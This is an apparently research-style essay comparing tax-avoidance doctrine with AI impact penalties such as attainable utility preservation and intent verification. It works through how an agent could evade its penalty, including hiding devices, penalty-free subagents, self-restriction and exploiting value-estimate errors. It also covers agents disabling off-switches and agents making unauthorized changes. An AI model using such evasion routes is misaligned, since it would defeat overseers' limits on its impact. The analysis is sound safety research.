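In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares she wanted to sell. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it within days, so that she could report a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate. The new company did no other business. Each step followed the wording of the law on corporate reorganizations, but the US Supreme Court held that the plan wasn't the kind of reorganization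 the law meant. The court also affirmed that people may reduce their taxes by means the law permits. The new company resembles the evasion device because its only use was to reduce the tax.

Later courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, but they disagreed about whether a tiny benefit was enough. As Adney (2010) explains, the US Tax Court held in one case that a transaction's potential profit had to be more than nominal compared with the tax benefits. Other courts required only a reasonable possibility of profit, which even a nominal profit might satisfy. Their rule has the same weakness as the improvement test, because a taxpayer can add a small profit to a tax scheme just as the agent can add a scoop to its device.

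Congress wrote the doctrine into law in 2010 as section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code. The text, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, sets two conditions. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from that tax. If the taxpayer relies on potential profit, the expected pre-tax profit must be substantial in relation to the expected tax benefits, both measured at present value, though the statute doesn't give a percentage.

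A similar rule for the paperclip agent would compare an action's benefit with the penalty it saves. Making nine clips without a device would incur a penalty of 1.1, which the screen reduces to 0.1. The screen's benefit is 0.001, only 0.1% of the 1.0 penalty it saves. Honest work split into twenty small pieces would pass because no piece saves any penalty, so the rule avoids one of the problems with a fixed minimum. Combining the screen with a whole clip in one action would raise the ratio to 10%. Designers could still reject that, but adding several clips would raise the ratio further.

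#### Which step to examine

*Coltec v. United States* (2006) addressed this kind of combination. The industrial company Coltec arranged for one of its subsidiaries to take over responsibility for asbestos claims against another, in return for a $375 million promissory note. The subsidiary facing the claims then sold its shares in the subsidiary that had taken them over for $500,000 and reported a capital loss of nearly $379 million. Coltec argued that putting the management of the claims in a separate company had a business purpose. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, said it had to examine the transaction that produced the tax benefit, which was the exchange of the note for responsibility for the claims. The court found that this exchange had no real purpose apart from tax, and a good reason for the wider plan could not justify it.

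Designers could adapt this rule by finding the action that reduces the penalty on later actions and testing it alone. That would detect the screen if putting it up were a separate action. If the agent puts up the screen and makes a clip in one movement, a court can still consider the two purposes separately, but the formula works only if an alternative without the screen is available.

Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine*, a law firm's commentary, describes how Liberty Global moved a foreign company out from under its US parent in a plan designed to avoid US tax. In April 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 against Liberty Global. The majority judged the plan as a whole, even though it might contain ordinary business steps that would not normally raise the question of economic substance. According to Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win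 on Economic Substance* (2026), the plan generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings and profits, and the decision shows the importance of defining the transaction carefully.

The dissenting judge, Eid, thought courts should first decide whether the doctrine is relevant by examining how earlier courts had used it. Eid objected that the majority's standard, which depends on whether taxpayers sought a benefit Congress did not intend, leaves too much to courts and the government. In 2025, the US Tax Court had also required a separate decision about relevance. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* concludes that the new ruling provides no meaningful guidance on applying the doctrine. Courts still disagree about when to apply it and to which transaction, more than ninety years after *Gregory*.

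#### What courts add

Courts can consider what a law was meant to encourage. Someone might invest in solar power only because of a tax credit, but that is what the credit is for. In a brief, the National Association of Manufacturers (2024) argued that the tax code regularly authorizes benefits that would otherwise fail the economic substance test. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) argued that the economic substance doctrine isn't relevant when taxpayers choose among options the code allows. Both groups want to limit the doctrine, but the solar credit shows that their general point is sound, since doing something only because of a tax rule can be what lawmakers wanted.

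Similarly, the paperclip agent lays its protective mat only because of the penalty, and the penalty is meant to encourage that kind of care. A judge could distinguish the mat, which prevents damage, from the screen, which hides it, by asking what the penalty was for. Like attainable goal utility, the ratio of benefit to penalty saved can't make this distinction, because the mat also avoids a large penalty and makes no clips.

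Courts also judge transactions after they happen, using documents and testimony. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that some courts denied tax benefits because a structure had not produced its stated business benefit. Intent verification instead relies on the agent's prediction before it acts, so the screen still passes if the agent wrongly expects it to save wire.

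The law can also respond to avoidance without forbidding it. In *Gregory*, the court let the shares change hands but taxed them as if the new company had not been involved. Designers could similarly give the agent the penalty it would have incurred without the suspicious action. Putting up the screen and making nine clips would then score 0.901 − 1.1, or about −0.2, which is worse than the 0.3 for restraint. An agent that laid the mat and made four clips would also score 0.3, the same as without the mat. Laying the mat would not improve its score, but it would no longer add a penalty of 1.01. Designers would still have to identify the suspicious action and work out what the penalty would have been without it.

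The comparison with tax law has limits. A business that ignores taxes still faces other laws and social limits, and courts can compare it with many examples of normal business. An unconstrained optimizer might seize a factory, and nobody has a record of how one behaves. A taxpayer also can't be sure what a court will accept, and losing can be expensive even for someone who acted in good faith. Wallace and Cozart, the main drafters of a New York State Bar Association report on the statute, describe a strict-liability penalty of 20%, rising to 40% without adequate disclosure. But an agent that calculates the test itself can add exactly enough benefit to pass.

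Making the result uncertain would discourage only some evasion. In the scoop example, evasion scores 0.801 and restraint scores 0.3, so an agent that maximizes its expected score would evade unless it expected at least a 50% chance of the extra penalty of 1.01. Courts can also correct many of their mistakes by collecting the tax later, whereas an agent that wrongly passes the test may cause irreversible damage.

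## Subagents and penalties built from the agent's own goal

Most evasion devices fail Turner's test because an agent that cared only about its goal would have no reason to build them. Subagents, which are other agents that the first agent builds or programs, are harder to catch because an unconstrained optimizer might well build a helper with the same goal to get more done.

Suppose a paperclip agent has ten steps, each clip is worth 0.05, and there are enough parts for one helper. Building the helper takes two steps, and afterwards the agent and the helper each make one clip per step. If the agent starts building immediately, together they make 16 clips. If it spends the first step making a clip, the total is 15, and if it spends that step idle, the total is 14.

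| First action | Attainable goal utility | Improvement test | Greedy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start building the helper | 0.80 | Pass | Pass |
| Make a clip alone | 0.75 | Pass | Fail |
| Do nothing (∅) | 0.70 | Always allowed | Always allowed |

Both versions of the test accept the helper, and the exact greedy test even forbids the agent from working alone, so any protection has to come from the ordinary impact penalty.

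### Armstrong's corridor

Stuart Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020), a post on how a subagent could get powerful, gives an example in which the penalty is never triggered. A robot in a very long corridor earns a reward for stepping onto a distant blue button. Each turn it can move one square in any direction, handle anything in the eight squares around it, or do nothing. Every three squares there is an alcove with a glowing square inside. If the robot reaches one, it can teleport anywhere from then on, which in this world represents becoming very powerful.

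The penalty is based on one other goal, standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The attainable utility of that goal depends on how close the robot is to a teleporter. Suppose a reward loses 10% of its value with each turn of delay. A robot two moves from a teleporter can attain 0.9³, or 0.729, because it needs two turns to walk and one to teleport. AUP penalizes moving one step closer, which raises this value to 0.81, and moving one step further away, which lowers it to about 0.656.

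If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot always stays two moves from the nearest teleporter. The alcoves are alternately one and two squares deep, so the robot has to zigzag, but it reaches the blue button without gaining the power to teleport, as the penalty's designers intended.

Armstrong then gives the robot the parts for a subagent:

1. The robot assembles the subagent in a square to the side. It stays two moves from a teleporter throughout, and walking there itself is still the fastest way to the red button. The attainable utility stays at 0.729, so there is no penalty.
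2. It switches the subagent on and does nothing from then on. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, so doing nothing is free.
3. The subagent walks to the teleporter, gains its power and teleports to the blue button. The penalty measures only what the first robot could achieve, so the subagent's power doesn't count.

A powerful subagent could still change what the first robot is able to do, but Armstrong describes a way around each form of the penalty. If the penalty covers only gains in ability, the subagent can take the robot apart. If it also covers losses, the subagent can commit to teleporting the robot to the red button in two turns if the robot ever asks. The robot never asks, but its attainable utility stays the same because it could. One reader asked how the robot gets its reward when another robot presses the button. Armstrong replied that any robot on the button could count,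 or the subagent could cripple the first robot and carry it there.

Building the subagent is better than walking whenever walking would take more than three turns longer than building. Turner called the argument important and thought the main open problem for impact measures was keeping an agent's measured power from diverging from its actual power.

Intent verification would catch this subagent if the goal rewards reaching the button sooner. An unconstrained optimizer would walk to the teleporter itself and be on the blue button in three turns. Spending a turn building a subagent would delay that by one turn, just as doing nothing would, so the action fails both versions of the test. Armstrong's robot has a reason to build a subagent only because the penalty keeps it away from the teleporters. If the goal were to hold down two blue buttons at once, an unconstrained optimizer would also build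 a second robot, and the test would not flag the action.

### How far the subagent has to limit itself

Armstrong also described a general method that doesn't depend on corridors. AUP calculates each attainable utility as if the agent switched to the goal being measured, so the agent can instruct its subagent to dismantle itself if that switch happens on the next turn and otherwise to get to work. Because the subagent would disappear after any such switch, every attainable utility is the same as if the agent had done nothing. The agent never actually changes its goal, so the subagent is free after one turn.

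In the comments on *Appendix*, Armstrong suggested that the subagent doesn't have to dismantle itself, since it could help or hinder the first agent just enough to keep the attainable utilities level. The subagent has a motive to do this if it is given the first agent's whole objective, including the penalty, because the penalty still refers to the first agent's abilities and doesn't directly limit the subagent's own. A reader, Flo, objected that building something that will weaken the first agent should itself incur a large penalty unless the weakening is reversible. Armstrong answered that the subagent might need to be restrained only for its first action.

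An agent that builds a general-purpose assistant and programs it afterwards becomes more capable for a while, and AUP penalizes that. Armstrong's agent therefore has to design the restricted policy first and build the subagent around it. He argued that a superintelligent agent should usually find a way to do this, since no theorem rules it out. He did not prove that an agent always could, and he named this as the part of his case most open to criticism.

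Turner's longer comparison, in which the agent waits out the rest of the epoch, is harder to cheat. Armstrong noted that if the agent does nothing both in the calculation and in reality, the subagent can't tell the two situations apart and has to stay restrained in both. The agent could signal the difference by pacing up and down, but pacing would fail the improvement test.

Escaping the penalty completely also conflicts with passing the improvement test. The 2018 penalty covers every computable goal, including u_A, so a subagent that draws no penalty must leave u_A exactly as attainable as doing nothing would. The improvement test flags such a tie. One commenter suggested building and releasing a subagent slightly worse at the goal than the agent itself. This would leave the agent's own best prospects unchanged, so it would avoid the penalty but fail the test.

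But the agent doesn't need a penalty of exactly zero. If u_A is one of a thousand equally weighted goals, a helper that raises the attainable utility for u_A by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged adds only 0.0001 to the raw penalty. Versions of AUP that use a few random goals may leave u_A out. The helper passes the improvement test because it is useful. Its only wasteful part is the instruction that keeps attainable utility for the other goals unchanged. If the agent writes that instruction in the same action as the rest of the program, without using extra time or resources, the helper also passes the greedy test.

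### Turner's 2020 penalty

In 2020 Turner proposed a penalty that would remove this gap by measuring only the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. An agent usually gains power to do better at its goal, so he reasoned that an agent penalized for getting better at its goal would have no reason to gain power.

The 2020 version counts rewards at each step instead of scoring the whole epoch. Let R(a) be the reward that action a brings immediately, and F(a) the most reward the agent could then expect from the next step onwards. V is the most it could expect from now on, including this step, and Q(∅) is the most it could expect if it did nothing for one step. The agent's score for an action is

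R(a) − λ × max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V − Q(∅))

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Turner reached this formula through four changes to a simpler one, which penalized any change in the attainable utility of some other goal and divided it by what was attainable after doing nothing.

The first change replaced the other goal with the agent's own, so that the measured goal and the real goal were the same. When they differed, the agent could use a device that detects which goal it is pursuing, as in observational wireheading, to hold the measure steady while its power to achieve its real goal grew. Survival had this flaw, although it had looked like a good measure of power because an agent that gathers resources or takes over the world is harder to switch off.

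Turner next removed the immediate reward from the penalty, so that it would penalize the agent for gaining power and not for every reward it earned. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the change is safe only if the agent can safely pursue rewards one step at a time.

The third change was to the denominator, since the old formula's penalty shrank as the agent grew more powerful. Turner thought that raising attainable utility from 0.9 to 0.99 probably takes much more power than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, so small gains near the top should still be penalized heavily. The new denominator, V − Q(∅), is what the agent loses by idling for one step. If the best action brings no more immediate reward than idling, its whole advantage is in future reward, and the penalty is about λ however small that advantage is. If idling is itself optimal, the denominator is zero and Turner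 has the agent do nothing.

Finally, Turner stopped penalizing decreases because he didn't want to penalize caution, and a cautious agent often passes up chances to do better at its goal. This change also lets the agent use up a one-time opportunity without penalty.

Turner checked the formula in the off-switch grid world that he and his colleagues had used to test AUP. The earlier agent disables the switch and finishes the level whenever λ is 1 or less. Its only substantial penalty comes from finishing the level, which makes the other goals unreachable, and not from disabling the switch. That penalty is about λ, against a reward of 1. The new agent disables the switch only when λ is 0.125 or less. It isn't penalized for finishing, but it is penalized for following the best route beforehand. Eight steps with a penalty of λ each would produce roughly this threshold.

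The new agent therefore accepts shutdown over a wider range of weights. But an agent that accepts shutdown in this level earns no reward, so we learn little from this result about whether the penalty allows useful work.

### Objections to the redesign

Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on a different impact measure, objected that the new penalty can't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle. A penalty based on random goals has some chance of covering whatever people care about, because breaking or using up things makes some of those goals harder, but a penalty based on the agent's own goal doesn't have this advantage. She gave the example of an AI that is rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks would make it better at its goal, so the penalty would apply. Accidentally letting a virus escape could kill most people, but the penalty would be zero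 because the escape wouldn't make the AI any better at designing viruses.

Turner agreed that the new penalty would do badly in environments built to test for side effects. But he was concerned with superintelligent agents, and thought they would cause catastrophes mainly by seeking power. He argued that as long as people still had power over a smart enough agent, it would avoid breaking vases because breaking them would get it into trouble. Krakovna wasn't convinced that power-seeking would be the main cause of catastrophe, since pandemics and accidental nuclear war don't require anyone to take over the world. Turner's argument also fails for the virus, because fear of punishment doesn't prevent accidents, and people may be unable to punish anyone afterwards.

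Krakovna also expected the agent to either do nothing or simply maximize its reward, depending on λ, because the penalty directly opposes the task. She wanted an experiment with at least three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, does so while taking over the world, or does nothing. Turner had tried the formula only on the off-switch level, which can't show whether any value of λ produces the first outcome.

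Shah doubted that it made sense to tell an agent to pursue a goal without putting itself in a better position to achieve it, because pursuing a goal over time largely consists of doing that. Turner compared the instruction to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without raising production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that produced fewer defects. The instruction sounds clear for a factory because people have a rough idea of what counts as new capacity, but the formula can only use F(a) to identify it.

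Another reader pointed out that a paperclip agent has to reach for the wire before it can bend it, and that reaching earns nothing immediately. Designers could reward the reaching, but they couldn't reward a clever method they hadn't thought of. Turner accepted much of this. He called it weird that the formula penalizes an agent for moving towards its objective. About a year after proposing the formula, he said that penalizing average gains across many goals led to more sensible incentives. He still thought there might be a good way to penalize an agent for becoming better at its own goal.

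### What satisfies both

The 2018 improvement test and the 2020 penalty both depend on how an action changes the agent's prospects for its own goal. The test requires the action to improve those prospects, while the penalty applies to any improvement in the future part of them.

Suppose goal utility is the sum of the rewards from each step, with no discount for delay. The improvement test requires

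R(a) + F(a) > R(∅) + F(∅)

and the 2020 penalty is zero only if

F(a) ≤ F(∅)

Together these give

R(a) − R(∅) > F(∅) − F(a) ≥ 0

An action can therefore satisfy both without a tradeoff only if it brings more immediate reward than doing nothing and that gain exceeds any loss of future reward. Discounting future rewards doesn't change this.

In the example with the helper, only making a clip qualifies.

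| First action | Immediate reward | Best future reward | Improvement test | 2020 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a clip | 0.05 | 0.70 | Pass | 0 |
| Start building the helper | 0 | 0.80 | Pass | λ |
| Build a device that only hides impact | 0 | 0.70 | Fail | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.70 | Always allowed | 0 |

The combination blocks the hiding device and attaches a large penalty to the helper; neither safeguard does both alone. It is also very restrictive. If a clip takes five steps to make, the first four bring no immediate reward, so each of them either fails the test or draws a penalty. If the reward arrives only at the end of the epoch, no earlier action can qualify.

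An action that qualifies can still be unsafe. If Krakovna's AI completes a virus and lets it escape in the same action, the AI earns an immediate reward and gains no future ability, so both safeguards can fail to block the action.

### When building and pausing are equally good

Turner hoped the 2020 penalty would rule out subagents because it measures exactly the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, so the agent shouldn't be able to hide an increase in that ability. Armstrong replied privately with a subagent construction that still evades the penalty, based on a problem ofer had found earlier. It resembles ofer's delay device, except that the subagent itself causes the delay.

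The agent needs N turns to build a subagent. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent is programmed to restrain it for one turn before maximizing the reward, so both lose that turn. If the agent finishes one turn late, the subagent starts maximizing the reward immediately. Suppose there are 100 turns, construction takes ten, and the subagent then earns 0.01 per turn.

| | Subagent ready after | Turns spent on restraint | Turns of work | Total reward |
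|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep building | 10 turns | 1 | 89 | 0.89 |
| Pause once, then finish | 11 turns | 0 | 89 | 0.89 |

Continuing leaves the agent no better off than pausing, so F(a) equals F(∅) and the 2020 penalty is zero. The improvement test flags the step for the same reason. The test must catch the agent at this stage because, once the subagent is running, the first agent can stay inactive for the rest of the epoch, and neither the test nor the penalty ever applies to inaction.

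If nothing is better than pausing, the denominator, V − Q(∅), is also zero, and under Turner's special rule the agent does nothing. But Armstrong assumed only that building is close to optimal, so a better action may exist. For example, there might be a loose clip worth 0.02 that will roll away next turn. Picking it up takes one turn, like a pause, and leaves a total of 0.91. The denominator is then 0.02 and the penalty for building is zero. But building is no longer the best choice, so the exact greedy test flags it too.

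Turner's trick of making a device work only 99% of the time helps less here than it did in 2018. If the subagent has a 1% chance of skipping the restraint, continuing is worth 0.8901 and passes the improvement test by 0.0001. If continuing is also the best action available, the denominator is 0.0001 and the agent incurs the full penalty λ. With the loose clip in reach, the denominator rises to 0.02 and the penalty falls to 0.005λ. To evade both safeguards this way, an agent would need to have a better action available, and not take it, at every step of the construction.

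### Restricting one's own future

Armstrong thought the subagent was the clearest example of a more general problem. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can change its attainable utility, and so redefine what the penalty measures.

In another of his grid worlds, the agent starts eight moves from a red button and is penalized if it gets any closer. The short route to its goal passes near the button, so the agent has to take a longer route of 28 steps. A subagent could walk the short route in nine. The agent could also take the short route itself if it first disabled its own ability to turn. It could then never reach the button, so passing close to it would no longer count as a gain in ability.

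Intent verification flags that step if the agent takes it separately, since a turn spent disabling itself brings the goal no closer than an idle turn. But the agent can manipulate this test in a similar way, by changing what would happen if it did nothing. For example, the earlier agent has ten steps and earns 0.1 per clip. In its first step, it could make a clip with one arm and use the other to set the workshop to lock permanently if the agent is ever idle. It could still reach 1.0, so the step passes both versions of the test.

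From the second step on, doing nothing leaves only 0.1, the value of the first clip. Building an evasion device leaves 0.9 and passes the improvement test by a wide margin, so requiring a minimum benefit wouldn't rule it out. The greedy test still flags the device because making another clip would leave 1.0. AUP may also penalize the agent's later work if other goals depend on the workshop, since every action would then differ sharply from letting the workshop lock.

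Turner broadly agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis and wondered whether some design would give an agent no reason to restrict itself. He first argued that people had declared AUP doomed several times and that each problem had turned out to be a fixable design choice. Later he thought it somewhat more likely than not that this problem had no clean solution, though he said he hadn't thought very hard about it. Armstrong had long suspected that all impact measures fail for the same reason, which he couldn't put into words. He was surprised that part of AUP still worked. When the penalty compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted, a subagent can get around the limit on gaining power but generally not the limit on losing it.

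In 2018, Turner published sixteen criteria for a good impact measure. One was that the measure should penalize creating high-impact successors as much as it penalizes the agent's own impact. Another was that nobody should have to list every possible failure to be confident in the measure. In a note he has since added to the list, Turner says he no longer endorses this way of grading impact measures and refers readers to his later work on what impact is.

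## Computing what an unconstrained optimizer would do

One of Turner's sixteen criteria required an impact measure to be computable, or at least to have an obvious approximation. Turner marked AUP as meeting it, but he wrote in 2018 that he didn't know how to make AUP tractable while keeping its other properties. Intent verification has the same problem. In the examples so far, the attainable goal utilities were given. A real agent would have to calculate or estimate them, and the verdict often depends on a difference of a hundredth or less.

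### Exact planning

Calculating attainable goal utility requires checking every possible sequence of actions and observations to the end of the epoch, which Turner suggested should last a hundred years. With ten actions and ten observations, each step multiplies the number of branches by 100, so ten steps produce 10^20. A computer that checked a trillion branches per second would need about three years for ten steps and about 300 years for eleven.

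For an agent that could plan exactly, the test would add little computation. Such an agent already has to search this tree to choose its plan, and AUP also requires it to calculate attainable utilities for many other goals. A single pass for u_A also gives the test's result at every later position, because it finds the best continuation from each one.

Exact planning is feasible in small worlds where many histories lead to the same situation. If a world has only 1,000 situations, the planner can evaluate each one once per step, and ten steps take about a million calculations instead of 10^20. This shortcut requires a goal that depends only on the current situation or adds up rewards along the way. Turner's goal utility can depend on the whole history, and realistic environments have far too many situations to list, so a working version of the test would need estimates.

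### Learned value functions

A value function predicts the score an agent can expect from a position or after an action. Designers can train a neural network to make this prediction, so the agent can look up two numbers instead of searching the tree. For intent verification, designers would train the network on u_A without the penalty.

If each prediction may be wrong by up to 0.01, the difference between two of them may be wrong by up to 0.02, because a network may overrate one action and underrate the other. Errors that shift both predictions equally cancel out. Overman and Bayati derive the same factor of two for errors in their overseers' scores.

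Ties are the worst case for the improvement test. Building the paperclip agent's evasion device leaves the same goal utility as doing nothing, so any error in the device's favour lets it pass. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a useless step passes half the time. A device that takes ten useless steps to build would pass all ten only about one time in a thousand if the errors were independent, but an agent that considers thousands of designs would probably find one that passes. A trained network also makes the same error each time it sees the same input, so the agent could exploit that error repeatedly.

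The greedy test also errs because it compares an action with the highest of many estimates. Suppose ten actions are all optimal and the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest estimate will be about 0.015 too high on average, and the exact test will wrongly flag nine of the ten actions.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) found that the value networks used to train language models on mathematics problems did barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Most steps made little difference to a model's chance of solving the problem, so the networks had to distinguish between nearly equal options, as they would have to in intent verification.

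Better value networks are possible. *VETTA* (2026) introduces one that estimates values for each turn of an agent's work and for each token, or piece of text. Agents trained with it had higher overall success rates on four benchmarks than agents trained by the competing methods, with or without value networks. This is encouraging for training, where errors in individual estimates can partly average out over many updates. Intent verification needs more accurate individual estimates because it uses them to permit or forbid particular actions.

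Intent verification requires an estimate of how well the best possible agent would do, but value networks in this kind of training usually estimate how well the current model would do if it kept acting as it does now. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to credit individual steps, also covers methods that ask a language model to evaluate intermediate states. Asking the language model how well an ideal agent would do from each state would give the right kind of estimate, but it would still be a guess.

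Turner's preference for small actions makes the estimates harder to use. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that as time steps get shorter, the gaps between the values of the actions available at a given moment shrink toward zero, in proportion to the step length. Researchers have therefore trained networks to estimate the gap divided by the step length. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that, under its assumptions, this rescaled quantity approaches a stable limit. Rescaling helps with useful work, which adds to the goal at a steady rate, but not with a useless step, whose gain over doing nothing is still zero after rescaling.

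### Sampled rollouts

Another method is to simulate the rest of the epoch many times after each action and average the results. Each simulation is called a rollout. If the simulator is accurate and the agent follows the right policy, the average has random error but no systematic error.

Suppose single rollouts have a standard deviation σ of 0.2 and the true difference d between two actions is 0.005. For a 95% margin of error as small as the difference, the number of rollouts needed for each action is

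n = 2 × (1.96 × σ / d)² = 2 × (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.005)² ≈ 12,300

Even this many rollouts would detect the difference only about half the time, because half of the estimates would fall below 0.005. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 25,100 rollouts per action.

The table applies the formula to earlier examples, assuming the same standard deviation.

| Action compared with doing nothing | True difference | Rollouts per action |
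|---|---|---|
| Make a whole clip | 0.1 | 31 |
| Make a twentieth of a clip | 0.005 | 12,300 |
| Start ofer's 99% delay device | −0.00099 | 314,000 |
| Take one step towards control with that device running | 0.00001 | 3.1 billion |

Dividing an action into smaller ones therefore quickly increases the number of rollouts needed. If a clip is divided into 20 equal pieces, each piece needs 400 times as many rollouts as the whole clip, so checking all 20 takes 8,000 times as many.

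Designers can reduce the number of rollouts needed by simulating both actions with the same random events. Much of the noise then affects both results equally and cancels out. With a correlation of 0.99 between paired results, about 123 rollouts per action would be enough in the first example. This requires a simulator that can replay its random events exactly.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value network with rollouts. They returned a model to an intermediate step of its solution, sampled several continuations and averaged their success. This outperformed training with a value network and matched its best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Rollouts were practical because the researchers could restore any earlier step by giving the model the text up to that point. An agent that has sent an email can't return to the moment before it, so rollouts from that point would require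 simulating everyone who received it.

The choice of policy matters as much as the number of rollouts. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled from the model they were training, which suited their purpose. Doing the same with a penalized agent would break the test, because the rollouts would still include actions chosen to avoid the penalty. Suppose the paperclip agent builds its evasion device at the first step and then makes nine clips, for a goal utility of 0.9. If it idles at the first step instead, it builds the device at the second and makes only eight clips, for 0.8. Building the device therefore scores higher than idling and passes the improvement test.

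### A second policy trained without the penalty

Designers could instead train a second agent on the same goal without the penalty. They could replace the greedy test by checking which action the second agent would choose in the first agent's position, or replace the improvement test by letting the second agent take over during rollouts.

Training a second agent without the penalty shows what that agent would do, which may be far from the best possible. The agent may have failed to learn a useful method, so actions that prepare for that method look pointless. It may also choose differently between two equally good actions. It may perform badly in situations it rarely saw in training. For example, an agent that learned to seize factories may act poorly when given a half-finished handmade paperclip.

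### What the AUP experiments tested

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on intent verification itself, but Turner and his colleagues tested AUP with learned attainable utilities, first in small grid worlds and then in a much larger environment.

In the 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues used five levels. In four of them, an agent had to reach a goal without causing a particular side effect, which was pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and was not supposed to put it back. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. The researchers subtracted 2 points from an agent's score for a side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction.

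The agents learned attainable utilities for 30 random goals over 6,000 episodes, acting entirely at random for the first 4,000. Most then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. With five possible actions and no randomness, there were only about two million action sequences, so exact planning was easy.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
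| AUP, looking several steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, comparing one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, comparing with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, comparing with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalizing only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, an earlier penalty | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
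| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The vase and pallet levels check whether a penalty causes new bad behaviour. The agent without a penalty passed both, while some of the penalized agents put the vase back or went out of their way to stop the pallet. This fits the idea behind intent verification. The improvement test would have flagged putting the vase back, because the agent had already earned its reward and could gain nothing more. The exact greedy test would have allowed it, because with nothing left to gain, every action was equally good.

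The researchers also proved that the learned utilities converge to the correct values in a finite world if the agent explores without limit. This result is reassuring for a level with a few dozen situations, but it doesn't show how large the errors will be when training stops early in a larger world.

SafeLife is a larger world, made up of levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. It has billions of possible situations, and a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones, and the reward does not penalize it for disturbing the green patterns. The measure of side effects is how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

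In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained most of their agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The AUP agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the one extra goal in the penalty. A second network learned the goal's attainable utility over a million steps, and the agent then trained with the penalty for 3.9 million steps. For each task, they generally used four sets of eight levels, with five random seeds per set.

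| Task | Reward compared with PPO without a penalty | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easier version | Higher | 27.8% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A simpler penalty on every change to the starting grid reduced side effects more than AUP did on two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself. But the agent with this penalty earned less reward, and on the task with random yellow cells it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

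These results are good for AUP but pose a problem for a test that uses an unpenalized policy as its standard. On two tasks, the penalized agent earned more reward than the PPO agent that had trained for reward alone. The PPO agent had therefore not maximized reward, and some of the AUP agent's better moves could have looked like mistakes when compared with its choices. The researchers also trained a second agent without a penalty, using another common method called DQN. It did extremely poorly on the task with random yellow cells, though it eventually earned more than AUP on the easier grey-cell task. The test could have judged the same action differently depending on whether it used PPO or DQN as the standard.

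Estimation errors can also be hard to diagnose. In the grid-world experiments, adding more random goals reduced side effects without hurting performance, but in SafeLife, going from one extra goal to eight cut the average reward from 30.9 to 0.2. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who thought that a better understanding of the learned value functions would help explain it. They also found that more complicated extra goals were harder to learn. Intent verification would need only one more value function, for u_A, but would use it to compare much smaller differences.

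### Language-model agents

By 2026, researchers were measuring side effects in agents built on language models. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed 95.1% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing unintended harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that removing an explicit statement of what Claude Code was allowed to do from its prompt raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

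These results suggest which ordinary mistakes intent verification would catch, but they don't measure evasion, because none of the agents was trying to avoid an impact penalty. In one task from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asks an agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and some agents also comment on an internal ticket. The comment doesn't help with the reply, so the test would flag it. In another task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two with that subject. An unconstrained optimizer could forward both to be sure of sending the right one, so the test might not flag an agent that does the same. The benchmark instead checks each change against a list of what the user authorized, which is quick to do, but every task needs such a list.

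*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on side effects. Its agents could do favours for one another, and some of those favours harmed an absent team. In the cases designed as traps, penalizing harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from agents helping less. Because the penalty applied to the same harm that the researchers counted, the test showed little about whether agents would hide harm from a less reliable measure.

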